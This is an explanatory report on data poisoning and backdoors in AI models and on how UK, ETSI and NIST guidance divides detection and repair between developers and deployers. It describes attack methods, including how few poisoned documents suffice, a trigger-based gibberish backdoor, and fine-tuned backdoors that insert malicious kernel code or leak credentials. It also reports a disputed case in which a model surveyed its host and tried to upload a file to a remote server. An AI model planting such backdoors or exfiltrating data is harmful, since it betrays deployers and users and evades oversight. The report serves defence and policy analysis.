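# Who finds and fixes poisoned AI models: the division of responsibility between developers and deploying organisations

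## What a poisoned model is and who is in a position to act

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text, code or images in the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that the model behaves as the attacker wants, often only when a particular cue appears. Without that cue, a poisoned model can work as well as a clean one.

Many organisations run models that another company trained, which raises the question of who is responsible for finding and fixing poisoning. People often treat a poisoned model like a fault in open-source software, expecting the developer to find the problem and publish a corrected version, and the organisations that use the model to install it. This assumes that the developer can find and remove the poisoning, and that the corrected version will reach everyone who runs the model. Whether those assumptions hold depends on how poisoning gets into a model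 and on who holds the data, the model and the records of its use.

### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next. It computes each prediction using its weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Engineers start with random weights and run the model on a huge collection of text. As it runs, a training program automatically adjusts the weights in small steps to make the actual next token more probable.

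This first stage, pretraining, draws heavily on the public web. The developer then trains the model on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and anyone who has the weights and some computing power can do it.

The training program cannot distinguish planted passages from genuine ones. If enough passages pair an odd phrase with a certain kind of output, the weights encode that pairing just as they encode the association between Paris and France. A planted behaviour that stays hidden until a cue appears is called a backdoor, and the cue is called its trigger.

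A trigger can also be a kind of task. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE describes fine-tuning a backdoor into five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All of the models' outputs for these requests contained malicious code. The models behaved normally on every other task he tried, so a tester who didn't try kernel files would have passed all five.

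### Poisoned weights and infected files

People also use "malicious model" to mean a model file that carries ordinary malware. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run arbitrary code as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can hide a program in such a file without changing what the model has learned. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models.

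Ordinary security scanners can find a malicious program hidden in a model file because they look for executable instructions or known malware. A file of poisoned weights may contain neither. It holds the same kind of numbers as a clean file, in the same arrangement, and only their values create the backdoor.

*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the code-security company Semgrep, explains that an analyst who distrusts a compiled program can take it apart and work out everything it does, but nobody can do that with a model, even with all its weights. Microsoft published research in February 2026 towards a scanner for learned backdoors, but that is a specialised tool that does a different job from a malware scanner. A clean malware scan is therefore no evidence that a model is free of poisoning.

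### How much planted text it takes

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, and even 0.1 percent of a very large dataset is more than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the dataset's size. The work was a collaboration between the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI).

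The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights here). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or around 260 billion tokens for the largest model, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether extra clean data would reduce the poison's effect. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

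The study used a crude backdoor. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the connection would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that gibberish has the advantage of being measurable during pretraining, whereas researchers can often test reliably for insecure code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

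To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave the models 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of their outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size at the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

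The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent for the smallest model. The attack worked on both, although the proportion of poison differed by a factor of more than 20.

The same pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. They varied the rate of poisoning between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

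They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the requests included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights they didn't have, by sending their examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

A bigger dataset does little to protect a developer by diluting the poison. The developer has to find a few hundred poisoned documents among a very large number, and this gets harder as the dataset grows.

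The study acknowledges several limits. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial models, and whether the pattern continues in larger models is unknown. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or to get around a model's safeguards. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so it did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

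The attacker must also get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic regards as the main difficulty. This may not be hard with web text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, a staple of training data.

### Poisoning someone else's model

An attacker who cannot reach the developer's training data can instead fine-tune a finished model. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, did this in 2026 with an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The job took about an hour and cost less than $100.

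Her ten examples can't be compared directly with the 250 documents, because she adjusted a finished model, whereas the larger study planted its main backdoor while training models from scratch, and the two backdoors produced different behaviour. Her figures also come from press coverage of one person's experiment, but others have done much the same thing. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials.

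Attackers may not need to retrain the whole model. Some newer models have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training, and Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering this memory. Help Net Security reports that in one experiment they changed about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters.

In all these cases the original developer may have done nothing wrong. Its training data and published weights can be clean while a copy under a similar name on a download site is poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, as two separate routes of attack. Someone has to establish whose training poisoned a model before it makes sense to ask "the developer" to fix it.

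### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The publicly confirmed cases of model poisoning so far are all experiments. In July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. That still appears to be true as of early December 2026, though there have been more demonstrations and some disputed claims.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argued earlier, in *Poison in the Pipeline*, that DeepSeek's R1 model had absorbed instructions from a public code repository for evading its safeguards. They inferred this from the model's behaviour, not from DeepSeek's training records.

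The more recent dispute concerns Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as a routine security exercise. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the model instead surveyed the computer that hosted it and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 of them in that time.

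Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, so its presentation of the finding calls for some caution. It did not claim to have found a backdoor. Outside researchers thought a more mundane explanation likelier, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's own servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics added that some of Cohere's follow-up tests had steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the first attempt came without steering.

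The by-product explanation looks more plausible, but Cohere could not settle the question. It had the weights and complete logs of what the model did, but not the training data. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports Cohere's conclusion that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say which explanation is right.

The absence of confirmed cases is some evidence, though weak, that poisoning of major models is uncommon. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, and an outsider who does notice odd behaviour may be unable to prove where it came from.

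### Who holds what

Six kinds of party have a part in the life of a model, and a single company can play several of them. (Standards documents use their own names for some of these roles.)

A data supplier provides training material. It may be a contractor who writes example answers, a group that publishes a dataset, or someone with a website. The developer trains the model and supplies it to others. An adapter fine-tunes an existing model, merges it with another, compresses it or converts it to a different file format, and so becomes the developer of the new version, known as a derivative. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes models. The deployer is the organisation that runs a model in its own products or operations, and the end user is the person who types in a question or relies on the result.

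What each party holds depends largely on how the developer supplies the model. A hosted model stays on the supplier's computers, and customers send requests to it over a network. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts and products vary.

| Party | Training data | Weights | Computing power | Usage logs | Knowledge of the use |
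|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Its own contribution | No | Rarely enough to train a model | No | No |
| Developer of a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Enough to retrain | Yes, within the limits of its contracts | Partial |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Enough to retrain | None from copies that others run | Little |
| Adapter | Only what it added | Yes, if the original is open-weight | Enough to fine-tune | Only if it also runs the model | The purpose it adapted the model for |
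| Model hub | Only datasets it stores | A copy of the files | Varies | Downloads, but not what people do with them | Little |
| Deployer of a hosted model | No | No | No means of retraining the supplier's model | Its own requests and the answers | Yes |
| Deployer of an open-weight model | Rarely | Yes | Enough to run it, sometimes to fine-tune it | Yes, if it keeps them | Yes |
| End user | No | No | None needed | Their own exchanges | Their own purpose |

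The developer is best placed to search for planted documents, since it is usually the only party with all the training data. It is badly placed to notice a backdoor that is triggered in another organisation's systems. If a bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it might see the model approve a strange payment, but the developer would not know unless the bank reported it. The bank could not trace the behaviour back to a document without the training data.

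Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the data it was trained on. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on what they disclose, gives Alibaba a score of zero for explaining how it acquires its training data. A deployer can therefore inspect the weights of Alibaba's models and still not know whose text they were trained on.

Who hosts a model also affects who does the practical work of securing it. Providers of hosted models often include filters and security monitoring, whereas open-weight models often come as files alone. In joint guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply those controls themselves.

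### Replacing a model and recalling one

A hosted model runs on computers that the supplier controls. If the supplier has a corrected version, it can replace the old one, and every customer's next request goes to the new model without anyone downloading anything. A supplier that offers several versions at once has to withdraw or replace each affected one, but it knows which versions it is running and can switch them off. It can also block requests that contain a known trigger before they reach the model while it works on a correction.

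The same arrangement would deliver a bad version to everyone just as fast, and because customers never see the weights, they could judge the model only by its behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that a developer cannot roll back the release of an open-weight model. The developer can slow the model's spread by stopping further downloads, and it can publish a safer replacement and hope that people switch to it. Copies already on other people's machines will keep working as before.

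The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what can happen when a problem is found after release, though the problem in this case was not poisoning. The model turned out to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material and was eventually withdrawn from distribution, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it still circulates widely.

Many deployers use a mix of the two arrangements without noticing. A company may pay a cloud provider for access to an open-weight model. For that company the model is hosted, and the cloud provider can replace it overnight, but the original developer cannot. The developer may not know that the provider is running the model, since many open-weight downloads require no account and leave the developer with no list of people to warn.

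## How standards divide the work between developers and deployers

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) has 13 principles, which cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Each principle contains numbered provisions, most of which assign a task to developers, to deployers (called "System Operators" in the code) or to both. Several provisions deal directly with data poisoning.

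The code is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to follow it has to meet every provision that uses "shall". Provisions that use "should" are recommendations, which the organisation can decline.

ETSI, a European standards body, used the UK code as a basis for its own standard, EN 304 223, adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), keeps the code's wording on poisoning almost unchanged but renumbers the provisions. For example, provision 8.2 of the UK code became 5.2.4-2. The numbers below are the UK ones. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

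A European standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code to match the standard, and that ETSI was still developing its procedure for assessing conformity. Companies could therefore claim to comply before outsiders had a finished ETSI procedure for checking the claim.

### Who counts as a developer

Under the code, anyone who creates or adapts a model is a developer. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs the result therefore has the duties of both developer and deployer. The European standard adds that a deployer who changes a system can become a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, a role with heavier legal duties.

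Businesses that sell or offer models but do not develop or deploy them are probably outside the code's scope. Read literally, this excludes model hubs that only store and distribute files, although a hub is an obvious place for an attacker to leave a poisoned copy. The European standard has no separate role for hubs either.

### Keeping records and using them

Provision 8.2 is based on the premise that developers will probably discover poisoned public data after training, if at all. Developers "shall" therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record "should" include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection (8.2.1).

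Those details determine whether the record is useful. Suppose researchers find that an attacker controlled a group of web pages for three weeks in March. A developer that logged addresses and dates can check whether it collected those pages in those weeks. An entry that says only "public web pages, collected in spring" arguably meets the requirement, but it is too vague for that check.

Deployers are not guaranteed access to these records. Developers "should" make their documentation, which "should" list the sources of training data, available to deployers, but neither is required.

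The code also requires developers, deployers and those who control datasets to check and clean data according to their access to it (5.4.1). For pretraining data, this duty usually falls on the developer alone. The provision does not specify how thorough the checks must be, though a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

A similar gap appears after deployment. Deployers "shall" log what the system and its users do (12.1), but only "should" analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, with data poisoning named as a possible cause (12.2). An organisation could therefore meet every requirement and record a backdoor's activity in full without anyone reading the logs.

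ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how four kinds of organisation might meet each provision. One is a mid-size software company that further trains an openly available model to detect fraud. In this example, a 20 percent jump in fraud signals sets off an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and rolls the system back.

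This works because the company did the training that went wrong. If the poison had been in the original model, the company could have seen the same jump and found nothing wrong in its own data. It would have needed the original developer's help, and the code doesn't require a deployer to tell the developer about suspicious behaviour. Developers and deployers "shall" each publish a policy explaining how to report vulnerabilities to them (6.4), but whoever finds a problem can choose whether to report it.

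### Testing someone else's model

Under the code, developers "shall" test models before release, and deployers "shall" test a system, with the developer's support, before putting it into service (9.1 and 9.2). Both "shall" also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (7.3). A deployer that follows the code therefore can't just accept the scores a developer publishes.

ETSI's examples make this less demanding than it sounds. A company that builds a chatbot on a hosted model can consult other people's evaluations or run its own tests, with a focus on major upgrades. Consulting an outside evaluation takes little effort and is a sensible way to check quality, but it provides little evidence about a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to test, such as the Linux kernel requests in AISLE's experiment.

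The code requires more of deployers that choose a model with poor documentation or security. They have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective controls and share the paperwork with end users (7.2 to 7.2.2). In ETSI's example, the fraud-detection company scans the file for hidden programs, tests the model against hostile inputs and tries it on low-risk cases first. It also hires former members of the team that built the model to help with testing. Few deployers will be able to hire such people, and the guide's inclusion of this step suggests how hard it is to test a model without inside knowledge.

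### Patches "where possible"

Provision 11.1 is the closest to ordinary software practice. Developers "shall" provide security updates and patches, where possible, and notify deployers, who "shall" pass them on to end users. The code does not define "where possible". The phrase might excuse a developer who has no technical means of removing a backdoor, or one who could retrain the model but thinks it would cost too much.

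Under the code, developers "shall" have contingency plans for risks they can't remove with an update (11.1.1), and deployers "should" be able to restore a known good state (5.3.1). For a poisoned model, that could mean going back to a version from before the poisoning. According to ETSI's guide, this won't always work, and someone may have to train a new model.

Provision 3.2 deals with threats that developers cannot resolve. Deployers must be told about these threats so that they can plan their own defences, and they "shall" then inform end users. The warning "should" describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. This is the code's nearest equivalent to a notice that a model has a backdoor and no fix exists. The provision does not specify who must tell deployers (the threat "shall be communicated to System Operators"), though the developer is the natural candidate. An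 open-weight developer, unlike a supplier of a hosted model, often has no list of customers to notify.

The code calls for more caution with a model update than with an ordinary patch. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new model and retest it (11.2). They "should" also help deployers evaluate and respond to the change, for instance by offering a preview or keeping several versions available (11.3). ETSI took a similar position in a separate specification on compliance checks, arguing in its announcement that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining (ETSI, 2026).

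Giving notice, like retesting, delays an update. Deployers "shall" tell end users before they update a model (7.4), and ETSI's guide suggests at least a month's warning, with a month to try out the new version. That suits a planned upgrade, but if an attacker is already using a backdoor, the notice period would leave the poisoned model running for another month. A deployer would therefore need to decide in advance when to cut the notice short.

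### What open-source developers have to do

Both the code and the standard state that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models, but neither lists which ones. The standard refers readers to ETSI's guide, where one of the four examples is a small organisation that builds a language model for legal work, releases it openly and earns money from support agreements.

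The guide exempts this organisation from very little that bears on poisoning. It does drop limits on how fast outsiders can query the model, since they run their own copies. Mostly the organisation does the same tasks by cheaper means:

- It gives people who contribute data a form that requires web addresses and timestamps, while a large commercial provider keeps an audit trail for all its public datasets.
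- It publishes an email address for vulnerability reports and promises to respond within 48 hours.
- It posts news of security updates on community forums, close to its regular monthly releases, where the fraud-detection company emails its customers.
- It invites outside experts to test major updates, including for poisoning.
- It encourages deployers to email it about odd behaviour, because it has no view of their logs.

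The guide also recommends keeping secure copies of old models and training datasets, so that the organisation can go back to an earlier version and release a new one if someone reports poisoning. This is a substantial demand on a small group, but it is probably the most useful recommendation for repairing a poisoned model, since the group can't remove the poisoned data and retrain if it has thrown the dataset away.

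Each of these substitutes puts more of the work on the deployer. A forum post reaches only people who read the forum, so a deployer who doesn't check it may never hear of the problem.

The example also covers only one kind of open-source developer, a small legal-software group. Alibaba and Meta release open-weight models too, and have far more money and staff. The guide offers no open-access example for a company of that size, so it is unclear whether such a company may use the lighter methods because its model is open or should do more because it has the resources.

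### The American approach

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidance six months before the UK code. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's framework for secure software to cover AI. It distinguishes between organisations that produce models, those that build systems with them, and those that acquire the systems.

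The document's technical guidance on poisoning is in places more specific than the UK code's. It gives high priority to analysing data for signs of poisoning before training, a task missing from the older software framework. It recommends scanning all models for backdoors. Organisations that acquire a model should also verify its origin and integrity and test it thoroughly before use. The document advises organisations to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They should consider being ready to switch a model off at any time and continue by other means, and should take into account the time and cost of a rebuild.

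The document is much less specific about who should do this work. Booth and colleagues describe a model that one organisation produces, a second hosts and others use, and they expect the parties to share responsibility. The acquirer can specify in an agreement with the producers who performs each task and how each party will show that it has done so. The table of tasks has a column for priority but none for the responsible party. The guidance is a starting point for organisations to adapt, and it does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems.

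IBM objected to this while the guidance was still a draft, in comments that NIST received on 31 May 2024 (NIST, 2024). *IBM to NIST* (Livesay, 2024) quotes the company's request for "a clear delineation of the roles and responsibilities for developers and deployers" across the document's practices. The final version, which NIST published that July, still left the split to agreement.

The recommendation to log and analyse all of a model's inputs and outputs supports IBM's point. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies on other people's machines, and the table doesn't assign the job to the deployers who can. After reading the document, a developer and a deployer could each reasonably conclude that the other was responsible for monitoring the model.

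The argument for NIST's approach is that no fixed division of responsibility suits every arrangement. A hospital that buys a finished product needs a different division from a bank that fine-tunes its own model, and a contract can set out each one. But both parties must be willing to negotiate, and a company that downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a standard licence and may never speak to the developer.

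Trade groups have pushed NIST to say more about deployers. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, criticised another NIST draft for concentrating on developers and neglecting deployers and the companies in between. That draft concerned people misusing powerful models. Their argument applies only partly to poisoning, because a deployer can often see a user's misuse directly but usually can't see the cause of poisoning.

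Newer American guidance will probably build on existing frameworks, including the 2024 guidance. NIST has been considering how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that almost all respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted additions to those frameworks rather than a new regime. If NIST follows that advice, it will have to use the additions to specify how developers and deployers divide the work, because the 2024 guidance doesn't.

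### The case for relying on developers

The developer usually has the data to trace a backdoor to its source and the computing power to retrain the model. If a thousand companies use the model, one successful repair by the developer could serve all of them. If they each investigated separately, they would repeat the same work with less information. Small deployers have no staff who could search a model for backdoors.

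The developer chooses which data to collect and how carefully to screen it. If deployers bear all the losses from poisoning, the developer has less reason to spend money on screening.

These arguments depend on the developer being honest, competent and still in business, which the standards largely assume. A developer that planted a backdoor won't report it, so a deployer that suspects this can't settle the question by asking the developer to investigate. It can't easily settle it alone either, as Cohere found with Alibaba's Qwen model. Relying on the original developer also fails if the poison entered when someone else later adapted the model.

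### The case for relying on deployers

A deployer knows what its model is connected to and what damage a wrong answer could do. It holds the logs, and it can cut off the model's access to payments or customer records the same day, without first finding the poisoned document. The deployer and its customers also suffer most of the harm, so it has a reason to act even when the developer does not.

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) predicted in *Securing AI* that responsibility would shift towards users. Their report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University covers security flaws in machine learning generally. A programmer can often correct a software flaw with a small change to the code, but a model learns its behaviour from data, so there is rarely a single line to correct. Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected fixes to be slow and incomplete, leaving users to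 reduce the risk themselves.

In image recognition, an attacker can fool a model by adding faint noise to a picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed extra training on more than a billion images. It lowered the model's accuracy from 79 to 62 percent, and the attacks still worked more than half the time.

They also cited OpenAI's decision not to correct the dataset and retrain GPT-3 after noticing a bug that affected the model. Doing so would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, and the company judged that the bug wasn't serious enough. A third concern was that if customisation makes each user's model slightly different, a flaw may affect only some models, and a single patch may not suit them all.

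This evidence applies unevenly to poisoning. Image noise exploits a general weakness in how models respond to inputs, which no clean dataset would remove. Poisoning comes from specific planted documents, so a developer that finds them can at least try training without them. The GPT-3 case is closer to poisoning because the developer had a possible repair and chose not to pay for it. OpenAI may have been right about that bug, but a developer could use the same reasoning to leave a backdoor in place if it thinks few customers will encounter the trigger.

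Lohn and Hoffman argued that users need to hear about unpatchable flaws because users are the ones accepting the risk. Disclosure rules at the time were mainly about informing vendors, and people sometimes kept a flaw quiet when no patch was possible. Their practical conclusion holds up better than the general prediction, and Provision 3.2 of the UK code implements much of their recommendation.

The predicted shift has only partly happened on paper. The 2025 standards still make developers responsible for patches, but they also give deployers a long list of duties. In practice, the shift has probably gone further for open-weight models, whose users often have to supply their own security controls.

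The weakness of relying on deployers is that most of what they can do limits the damage from a backdoor without removing it. They can also contain only behaviour they have noticed or anticipated, and the logs may look normal for a year before a trigger appears.

### The case for updating as with other software

Some official advice treats models much like other software components. A risk analysis for the Paris AI summit, hosted by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes AI systems as software systems and recommends securing them through existing good practice, including supply-chain and vulnerability management for open-source components. By contrast, ETSI (2026) said when announcing its standard that AI poses a security challenge that traditional software had not, with data poisoning among the new risks.

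Yet ETSI also makes the plainest recommendation to update models like software. For openly released models, it advises automatic updates "for both open-source code and model weights" and refers readers to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to update by default.

In ordinary security work, attackers exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated, and an organisation that deliberates over every patch will fall behind. Lohn and Hoffman cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit Britain's National Health Service especially hard because the service still relied on old Windows systems for which no patch was available. Likewise, if a developer has a good repair for a poisoned model, a deployer gains nothing by staying on the old version out of habit.

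But ETSI also advises that the automatic process test each release it fetches before installing it, a step the common view leaves out. This testing is difficult. A company can check automatically that a new model still answers its routine questions, but the poisoned version would have passed the same check, so a pass doesn't establish that the backdoor has gone. The comparison with software is therefore a fair guide to what a deployer should do with a sound repair, but it is little help in judging whether a repair is sound. Whether a developer can reliably remove a backdoor is a separate technical question.

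### Who acts first

The table assigns each task to the party best placed to start it, given what each party holds, and lists these assignments alongside the relevant provisions of the UK code. Where the code has no suitable provision, the assignment is a judgement.

| Task | Who acts first | UK code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where training data came from | Developer | Shall keep records (8.2); should include source and date (8.2.1) | Deployers have no assured access to the records |
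| Check training data for poisoning | Developer, with data suppliers | Shall check data they have access to (5.4.1) | No standard of thoroughness |
| Test a model before release | Developer | Shall (9.1) | No specific test for backdoors |
| Test a model before use | Deployer | Shall (7.3, 9.2) | Routine tests can miss an unknown trigger |
| Watch for odd behaviour in use | Deployer | Shall keep logs (12.1); should analyse them (12.2) | No duty to tell the developer |
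| Warn of a threat with no fix | Developer, then deployer | Shall (3.2) | Open-weight developers may not know who runs their models |
| Limit harm until a fix exists | Deployer | Should be able to restore a good state (5.3.1); developer shall have contingency plans (11.1.1) | An earlier clean version may not exist |
| Repair the model and release the new version | Whoever's training introduced the poison | Developer shall, where possible (11.1) | "Where possible" has no definition |
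| Test the repaired version | Developer, then deployer | Developer should (11.2); both shall re-run evaluations (7.3) | Neither may be able to show that the backdoor has gone |
| Put the repaired version into use | Deployer | Shall pass updates on to end users (11.1) | No deadline |
| Carry the repair into a derivative | Adapter | Has a developer's duty to provide updates (11.1) | No specific duty to follow repairs to the original model |
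| Take down a poisoned copy | Model hub | Probably outside the code's scope | No provision for copies already downloaded |

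## How developers look for poisoning in their data and models

A developer can look for poisoning before training, during training and after release. Before release, it usually does not know whether there was an attack or what the attacker planted. Once someone reports a trigger or a suspicious website, the developer has something specific to look for, which makes the search much easier if it kept good records when it collected the data.

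### Recording where each document came from

A program that collects web pages can save each page's address and collection time along with its text. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that the completeness of these records determines how far back anyone can trace a dataset. An address alone isn't enough, because web pages and commercial data feeds change without notice and may no longer contain what the developer collected.

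After cleaning the text, the developer needs to save a fixed copy of the dataset, called a snapshot, for each training run. It can then trace a model back to its dataset, and the dataset back to the original pages.

Developers can't fully trace what went into a model if any of the records are missing. A developer that buys a dataset has only the records its supplier kept. The developer also has to record the settings of the collection software, because changing one can alter what reaches the model even if the sources and the training program stay the same. An outsider can't check the records by repeating the training, because a second run on the same data won't produce exactly the same weights.

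### Filtering web text before training

Developers filter web text before pretraining, mainly for quality. They extract the text from each page, remove duplicates, drop pages that are very short, repetitive or in the wrong language, and score the rest. This leaves a much smaller collection of more readable documents.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested whether this process would remove text that an attacker had posted in public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. They replaced comments in their saved copies with planted text, then applied the filters that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used for its open Olmo models.

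Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained planted text, 5.5 percent passed every filter, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider this difference significant. Removing duplicates did not change the result. The filters discard most web pages of this kind, whether or not they are poisoned.

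Multiplying these rates gives 0.13 percent of all pages. That may be too high, since some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers' filters may work differently. Even so, 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo training data.

Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text and treating pages that accept anonymous posts as riskier. Developers could also flag recent additions by comparing copies of a page from different dates, but only if they recorded those dates.

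### Finding 250 documents among 300 million

Suppose a corpus contains 300 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that was enough to poison the models in experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter catches all 250 but also flags 0.1 percent of the clean documents. That adds about 300,000 clean documents, so only one flagged document in 1,200 is poisoned. Reviewing them all at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person, and the reviewer would have to recognise a poisoned document on sight.

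The developer could discard everything the filter flagged. Losing 0.1 percent of the corpus would probably do little harm to the model, so this is the sensible choice if the filter works.

But the developer would not learn whether anyone had attacked it. The number of clean documents the filter flags would vary by several hundred by chance, so another 250 wouldn't stand out. Without knowing about the attack, the developer couldn't warn other companies that had collected the same pages.

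A filter can also be useful without catching every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, so removing 150 might have been enough to stop it. But a developer doesn't know how many documents an attacker planted, so it can't tell when it has removed enough.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is also optimistic. Researchers often test filters at around 5 percent, and at that rate a filter would flag 15 million clean documents in this corpus.

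### Tests of filters on fine-tuning data

Recent tests of poison filters have mostly used fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than pretraining datasets. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results. Its filter calculates a gradient for each example, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. Ordinary examples mostly push the weights in a few main directions. Training on a poisoned example teaches the model both the normal task and the hidden connection between trigger and response, so its effect is spread across more directions. The filter flags examples where this spread is unusually wide.

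Zhao and colleagues tested a filter for poisoned training data against four kinds of attack on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10 percent of the examples poisoned. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and models trained on the remaining data never showed the backdoor.

The share of false alarms varied much more. On three of the datasets, about 5 percent or less of the flagged examples were clean. On the fourth, more than 40 percent were clean, and these made up roughly 8 to 10 percent of all the clean examples. A company with a small, expensive dataset might not want to lose that much clean data.

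These results may not carry over to pretraining, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. The lowest proportion of poison they tried was 1 percent, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining experiments. They also tested only attacks meant to make the model add a malicious link to its answer.

Other filters did much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary contributions. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter that looks for improbable text, limited to a 5 percent false alarm rate, caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in one task, fewer than flagging 5 percent of the data at random would have caught.

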